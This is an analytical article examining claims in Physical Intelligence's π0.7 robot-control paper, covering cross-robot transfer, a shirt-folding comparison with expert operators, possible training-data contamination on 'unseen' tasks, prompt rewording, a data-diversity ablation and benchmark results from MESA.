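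Hand positions are more useful when the new arm is missing from the training data. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports a test of a model trained on data from a six-joint UR3 and then run on a seven-joint Flexiv arm. A list of six joint positions would be an incomplete command for the Flexiv. With hand positions, average success was 62.2% on the Flexiv and 63.9% on the UR3.

But controlling a robot by hand position requires careful set-up. When Hwang and colleagues rotated the simulated robot's base by 15°, π0.5's successes fell from 108 to 25 out of 120 attempts, because the same command now sent the hand in a slightly different direction. They had the robot make six small test movements and used the results to calculate a correction, which raised successes to 110 without retraining the model.

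### Ten expert operators fold the same shirt

For comparison with π0.7's shirt folding, Ai and colleagues asked ten of the company's most experienced operators to fold a shirt with the same UR5e by remote control. The operators averaged 375 hours of experience across all robots and had practiced a lot with the light robot, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without practicing first.

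The people and the model had the same time limit and started with a T-shirt lying flat on the table, which is easier than pulling one out of a laundry basket. Each of three folds earned a point, and the finished shirt earned up to three more for quality. An attempt counted as a success only if it earned all six points.

| | Operators | π0.7 with subgoal images |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 90.9% | 85.6% |
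| Success rate | 80.6% | 80% |
| Number of attempts | 30, according to the paper | Not stated |

The operators' reported success rate of 80.6% doesn't fit 30 attempts, because 24 successes would give 80.0% and 25 would give 83.3%. It does fit 25 successes in 31 attempts, and no other total between 27 and 35 gives that rate. Their reported score of 90.9% also fits 31 attempts, as 169 of the 186 available points. Perhaps one operator made a fourth attempt, but the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

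π0.7's figures fit 15, 30 or 45 attempts, if the 80% is exact and attempts earned whole points. For 24 successes in 30, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 90%, so the result is compatible with any true success rate in that range. For 12 in 15, it runs from 55% to 93%.

The margin of error on the difference between the people and the model is wider still. With 31 human attempts and an assumed 30 by the robot, it is about

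$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.806\times 0.194}{31}+\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{30}} \approx 0.20$$

or 20 percentage points. The robot could really be about 20 points worse than the operators, or about 20 points better. With 15 robot attempts, the margin would be 25 points. Even these figures are probably too narrow, because three attempts by one person are not independent. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take roughly 125 attempts on each side.

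The two measures together also give the average score of the failed attempts, since every success earns all six points and any remaining points must come from failures. The operators' failures earned about 3.2 points on average, and π0.7's earned about 1.7. When people failed, they typically got about halfway, while the robot usually failed earlier or left the shirt in a worse state. This difference is uncertain too, because the operators and the robot probably had only about six failures each.

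### What it means to match an expert

The company's announcement says that π0.7 "matches" the success rate of expert operators trying the task on the UR5e for the first time. The operators were experts at remote control and at folding shirts with a different robot. The study doesn't show how π0.7 compares with someone who has practiced folding on the UR5e.

Also, only ten of the attempts were first attempts, and Ai and colleagues don't report results for the first, second and third tries separately. If seven operators had succeeded on the first try, eight on the second and nine on the third, the average would be 80%, but the trend would suggest that people soon overtake the robot. π0.7 doesn't improve in this way, because its weights stay the same between attempts.

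For the company's question, it still made sense to compare π0.7 with people who had never folded a shirt with these arms, because π0.7 hadn't either. π0.7 had some experience with the arms from other tasks, and the operators may have had some too. The paper plots the operators' hours on the UR5e but doesn't give the values, so it isn't clear how evenly matched the two sides were.

The result also matters for collecting data. If skilled people fail about one attempt in five on heavy arms, recording demonstrations on those arms takes a lot of work. A model that succeeds about as often could record its own without an operator, although people would still have to reset the shirts.

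### Robots that are missing from the training data

A company with a new kind of arm faces a harder problem than Physical Intelligence did with the UR5e, because Physical Intelligence had already connected its software to that arm and recorded other tasks on it. Domae and colleagues argue that success rates don't show this sort of preparation, and that researchers should report it. For π0.7, the most useful missing figure is how many hours of UR5e recordings the model needed before it could fold a shirt. Physical Intelligence's commercial service doesn't depend on transfer without new data, because customers fine-tune on their own recordings.

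Other developers aim to skip that stage. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (October 2026) introduced Dream-1, a model that the company says can control new two-armed robots without demonstrations recorded on them. It is meant for robots with parallel grippers, which all the robots in the π0.7 tests had.

Two research methods extend this transfer to hands with fingers. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) hides the gripper in the wrist camera's images, which removes the change in appearance that lowered performance so much in Hwang and colleagues' tests. The model was trained on a single type of gripper and then worked with another gripper, another arm and a five-fingered hand.

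KITE uses one network to predict where the robot should touch an object and from which direction. A second network, trained on a geometric model of each robot's body, works out how that robot can make the contact. In simulation, KITE averaged 86.4% over 12 combinations of task and robot. The best competing method averaged 53.3% on the ten combinations it could handle. KITE needs an accurate model of the new robot's body but no demonstrations from it, whereas π0.7 had to learn from recordings how the UR5e moves.

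## Are the new tasks really new, and did varied data make them possible?

Ai and colleagues call a task unseen if they did not deliberately collect data for it. The company's robots may still have done something similar by chance while doing other tasks. For instance, a robot tidying a kitchen could have closed an air fryer in a recording labeled only as tidying. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with so much data, it is hard to determine which tasks are truly unseen.

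A new pairing of task and robot is easier to confirm than an entirely new task. The company knows which machines it used to record laundry folding, so it can be fairly confident that the UR5e had never folded a shirt. To be equally confident that no robot had wiped a pair of headphones, someone would have to check every recording in which a robot holds a cloth.

The claim that the tasks are new is also limited mainly to robot data. Similar kitchen appliances appeared in other contexts in the videos of people and in outside datasets. Footage of a person using an air fryer may also have influenced the pictures generated for the air fryer test.

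### The search for air fryer footage

Physical Intelligence tried to find out where its robot had learned about air fryers. After "a lot of searching", Ai and colleagues found two episodes from a home, plus recordings of a Franka arm from the open dataset DROID. They say both home episodes show a robot closing an air fryer. But the label of one describes putting the basket on the left side of the counter, so that robot probably also handled the basket outside the machine.

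Press accounts count the footage differently. A TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana mentions two relevant episodes in total, one of a robot pushing an air fryer closed and one from an open dataset. The company's own page is the better source for the count.

The Decoder raised an objection based on the DROID clip in the company's video, in which a Franka arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. This is very close to loading a sweet potato. We compared the known footage with the test's scoring rules and found something similar in the training data for each of the four points.

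| Step that earns a point | Closest known footage |
|---|---|
| Open the air fryer | The Franka opens an air fryer drawer |
| Pick up the sweet potato | Robots pick up many other objects |
| Put it in the air fryer | The Franka puts a bottle in the drawer |
| Close the air fryer | A robot in a home pushes the basket in |

The Decoder compares this to data contamination in language models, where a test question also appears in the training text. Contamination is harder to detect in robot data because two recordings of the same task never match exactly, whereas software can search text for exact phrases from a test question. A search of the labels would also miss any air fryer that an annotator called a "machine" or didn't mention.

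π0.7 can't simply have replayed the clip. The Franka is a single arm with seven joints, while the mobile robot in the test has two arms with six joints each, so the recorded commands wouldn't work on it. The robot also failed to finish the task from a single command, which would be surprising if it had memorized the whole sequence. At the very least, π0.7 had to carry out the steps with a different body and a different object.

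### Half an hour of rewording

Prompting further complicates the air fryer result. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, told TechCrunch that an early experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that the rate rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour refining how it explained the task to the model.

The article doesn't give the number of attempts, but a jump this large is unlikely to be luck. If the robot made 20 attempts at each stage, it would have gone from one success to 19. It could evidently make the movements already, and the team needed to find a prompt that produced them. A low score on a new task may therefore be due to a poor prompt.

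It also means that people had adjusted the prompt on the task they were testing, so the prompt was not a first try, even if the task was new to the model. For a fairer measure of how the model would work for an ordinary user, testers could fix the wording beforehand or allow the same limited time for rewording on each new task.

If the prompt wording that worked closely matched the labels on the home episodes, that would support The Decoder's suspicion that the model was drawing on a few specific recordings. The ability would look more general if many different phrasings worked.

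### What the company's reply settles

Ai and colleagues accept that π0.7 may mainly be "remixing" skills from other situations, but reply that this is the essence of compositional generalization. They consider the practical result similar whether a behavior is truly new or a new combination of familiar parts, since a user can prompt the robot instead of collecting demonstrations.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects a new task to have no familiar parts. People also learn to use an air fryer by applying what they know about drawers and ovens, and we would still say they had generalized.

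It doesn't answer The Decoder's objection, however, which is about whether the air fryer is a good example of recombining skills. If one robot has opened drawers, another has handled potatoes and a third has used ovens, the model has to put the sequence together itself. But when a single clip already shows an arm opening an air fryer and putting something in, the model has most of the sequence and needs to transfer it to another robot and another object, which is a useful but different ability.

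The distinction affects which tasks will work next. A model that can recombine distant parts of its training data should handle an appliance that no recording contains, but a model that needs a close example will fail, and users won't know in advance which appliances the data covers. Shi told TechCrunch that it is "very hard to track down" where the knowledge comes from, or where the model will succeed or fail.

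The most direct test would be to remove the three known sources, retrain the model and repeat the task. That would be expensive for one appliance, but the company could test many tasks with a single retraining run by first removing the training data most similar to each one.

### Short tasks that nobody recorded

The sweet potato task needed coaching, but π0.7 could do some shorter tasks from a prompt alone. Ai and colleagues report that it worked well on several of these for which they had collected no robot data. The paper shows the scores in a plot but doesn't give the numbers.

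| New task | What the robot has to do | A likely relative in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| French press | Push the plunger through coffee to the bottom | Tamping coffee for espresso |
| Rice cooker | Pick up a scooper, scoop rice and pour it in | Scooping coffee beans into a grinder |
| Headphones and ruler | Wipe them with a cloth | Wiping a counter |
| Desk fan and gear set | Spin them | None known |

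The related tasks are inferences from other parts of the company's work. Wiping a counter is one of the sample training instructions in its announcement, and scooping coffee beans is one of the memory tasks described earlier, for which the company had already trained a specialist. Scooping rice instead of beans changes the food, the scoop and the container, but the order of the movements stays almost the same.

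Spinning a fan or a gear is more interesting because the training data has no obviously similar task. Ashwin Balakrishna, another researcher at the company, told TechCrunch that he bought a gear set at random and asked the robot to rotate a gear, "and it just worked." He said he could usually guess what a model would be able to do from its data, but recent results had surprised him.

His surprise is some evidence that the tasks are new, since he knows the data better than any outsider. But nobody can remember everything in a collection this large, and the company had to search hard to find its own air fryer footage.

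The scoring also varies by task. The French press task is worth one point, so the robot either succeeds or gets nothing, while the rice task is worth three and the robot can earn one just by picking up the scooper. The paper's appendix has no scoring rules for wiping or spinning, and the paper doesn't discuss how π0.5 or π0.6 did on these tasks. If the older models could also spin a fan, π0.7's success at it would be little evidence of a new ability.

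### Removing the most varied fifth of the data

To find out whether varied data made the new tasks possible, Ai and colleagues trained two more versions of π0.7, one without the 20% of the data with the highest task diversity and one without a random 20%. They tested both versions and the full model on some of the short unseen tasks.

The full model and the version trained without a random 20% of the data both did significantly better on every task than the version trained without the most varied 20%. The values again appear only in a plot.

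The random version controls for the possibility that performance dropped simply because the model had less training data. Both reduced models had the same amount, so the difference between them must come from which data was removed, apart from chance variation between training runs.

But the most varied fifth probably differs from the rest in several ways. It may come from more homes, include more kinds of object or have more detailed labels. Ai and colleagues don't explain how they measured task diversity, so it is hard to know what else they removed along with that diversity.

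The varied fifth may also contain the closest relatives of the test tasks. A random cut rarely removes every example of anything. If it deletes whole episodes independently, the chance that it removes all $k$ recordings of a rare action is

$$0.2^k$$

For an action with three recordings, that is 0.8%. Removing the most varied data could easily delete all three, because rare actions make a dataset varied. The robot might then fail at the French press because it had lost its only recordings of pushing a plunger or something like one, not because it had become worse at recombining skills in general.

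A third reduced version could separate these explanations by keeping most of the varied data but leaving out the recordings most similar to the test tasks. If it still did well, variety itself would be the likely cause. If it did as badly as the version without the varied fifth, the model probably depends on those similar recordings.

Even if the varied data helped because it contained examples similar to the new tasks, the result is useful to a company deciding what to record. A broad collection is more likely to include something similar to whatever a customer asks for. But the experiment covers only short tasks, so it doesn't show that varied data was responsible for the air fryer result or for folding shirts on the UR5e.

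### How often new tasks work

According to rough figures from Ai and colleagues, π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The UR5e's 80% success rate at folding shirts is at the top of the range for new work.

The range covers only the tasks that the company tested, which may not be typical of what a user would ask for. Ai and colleagues write that "some" short tasks work well without extra data, but they don't report how many they tried or how they chose the ones in the paper. The gear set, for example, is one of the reported tasks, and Balakrishna's story suggests that someone had already seen it work.

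Selecting tasks this way can greatly inflate the reported success rate. Suppose a team tries ten new tasks with true success rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The average is 45%, but the best four average 75%. If the team reports only those four, readers will expect the robot to succeed at a new task three times out of four, when it actually succeeds less than half the time. Choosing the tasks before the first attempt and publishing all the results would rule out this bias.

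The wording of prompts adds to the uncertainty. In the early air fryer experiment, rewording the prompt moved the result from far below the range to above it, with no change to the robot or the model.

### Does ability grow faster than the data?

In the TechCrunch interview, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, made the stronger claim that once a model starts to remix what it has learned, its capabilities go up "more than linearly with the amount of data."

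This is plausible. Suppose a robot can learn $m$ actions and $n$ kinds of object separately, and then apply any action to any object. The recordings it needs grow with $m+n$, but the tasks it can do grow with $m \times n$. With 10 actions and 20 kinds of object, it can do 200 tasks. Doubling both numbers doubles the recordings it needs but quadruples the tasks to 800. Many combinations make no sense, such as folding a mug, but the number of sensible ones could still grow faster than the data.

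The paper doesn't measure whether ability on unseen tasks rises faster than linearly with the amount of data. Its experiment with four amounts of folding data tested only one task, which was already in the training set, and the average quality of the data fell as the amount grew. The diversity experiment tested unseen tasks but compared only two amounts of similarly mixed data, the full set and the set with a random 20% removed. Two amounts can show that ability rises with data, but not whether the rise is faster than linear.

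Success rates are also a poor measure for testing the claim because they can't exceed 100%. A better test would be to train the model on, say, a quarter, half and all of the data, keeping the mix the same, and count how many tasks from a long list it could do at least 80% of the time. If the count more than doubled each time the data doubled, Levine would be right over that range.

The diversity experiment suggests that the variety of the data matters more than the amount. Two models trained on equal amounts of data performed very differently because one was trained without the most varied part. Another million recordings of the same shirt would probably add few new abilities.

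### How to measure novelty better

*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026), an outside project, offers a more careful way to define a new task. It is a set of simulated tests in which every model trains on the same demonstrations. The researchers made the training set, so they know what is in it. For a single arm, it has 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks.

The next experiments test different kinds of novelty separately. Every scene contains other objects that the robot could plausibly use, so it can't guess the task from the images. The table gives the success rates of three of Physical Intelligence's public models, fine-tuned on the single-arm set.

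| What is new in the test | π0 | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the arrangement and the surrounding objects | 43.1% | 46.5% | 62.8% |
| The target is on the other half of the table | 42.2% | 53.6% | 68.6% |
| A different version of a familiar object | 34.0% | 39.1% | 55.4% |
| A new combination of familiar steps | 27.5% | 28.9% | 46.7% |
| A kind of object missing from the training set | 11.6% | 8.4% | 26.4% |

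The rows use different tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. When Wilcox and colleagues compared matching tasks, new positions and new versions of objects generally lowered success. But all three models do much worse with new kinds of object, and an average over all the tests would hide this.

The researchers also measured whether a failed robot had done the wrong task or no task at all. Their language following rate, $L$, is the share of completed tasks that were the requested ones:

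$$L = \frac{S}{S+D}$$

In this formula, the robot does the requested task in a share $S$ of attempts and a different feasible task in a share $D$. For new kinds of object, π0.5 had an $L$ of 44.1% and an $S$ of 26.4%, which implies a $D$ of about 33%, so it completed a wrong task more often than the right one. For new combinations of familiar steps, $L$ was 81.5% and $D$ was only about 11%, so in most failures the robot completed neither the requested task nor a different one.

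By these categories, loading the air fryer could count as a new combination of familiar steps. If the DROID clip is similar enough to this task, the task counts only as a familiar sequence with a new object on a new robot. Reporting π0.7's results by category would make such disagreements easier to settle.

Wilcox and colleagues also tested whether more varied training tasks help. They added ten demonstrations each of 736 more tasks, which roughly doubled the training set, and trained for the same number of steps. π0.5's success rate fell from 46.7% to 45.6% on new combinations and from 26.4% to 23.0% on new kinds of object, but neither change was statistically significant. π0 improved clearly only when the target was on the other half of the table, from 42.2% to 54.4%.

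Differences between the two experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict π0.7's. MESA's extra tasks reused the same actions with different objects, and none overlapped with the test settings, whereas the varied fifth of π0.7's data may have contained both new actions and tasks closely resembling the test tasks. The experiments also differ greatly in scale, and MESA added variety only during fine-tuning, when the models had already learned most of what they knew. Still, MESA's result is a reason not to assume that any added variety will help.

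MESA controls only part of a model's training. π0.5 had trained on Physical Intelligence's private recordings before the test, so it may already have seen kinds of objects that are missing from MESA's demonstrations. The tasks are also simulated, and most involve picking things up and putting them down. Only a developer with access to all the training data could apply the same method fully to a model like π0.7, by choosing the test tasks and then removing similar tasks from the data before training.

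### Tests by outsiders

Nobody outside Physical Intelligence appears to have published a test of π0.7. Wilcox and colleagues cite the model but tested its predecessors, whose weights anyone can download. The unpublished weights of π0.7 are a bigger obstacle to outside validation than the one the company's team described to TechCrunch, that robotics has no real standard benchmarks. RoboArena, where people compare robot models without knowing which is which, already has scores for π0, π0-FAST and π0.5.

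Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (23 November 2026) ranks robot control models across several benchmarks, with general language models in the top two places. Nine of the top ten models came out in the three months before the article, so at most one of the ten could be as old as π0.7.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that separates practice from scoring. Each language model gets five practice episodes per task with a simulated humanoid and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then scored on the same tasks in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. This measures adaptation to new scenes, not new tasks, but every model starts with the same known amount of practice. An outside test of π0.7 could similarly fix the amount of coaching and rewording allowed before scoring.

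Physical Intelligence's commercial service gives outsiders some access to its newer models, and early results include a wheel loader that fills dump trucks with nobody in the cab. But the company chose these examples and published no success rates for them. Its partners also collect demonstrations, train a model, test it and use the failures to decide what to record next. Their results can therefore show how well the models adapt to new data, but not whether a robot can do a task that nobody has recorded.
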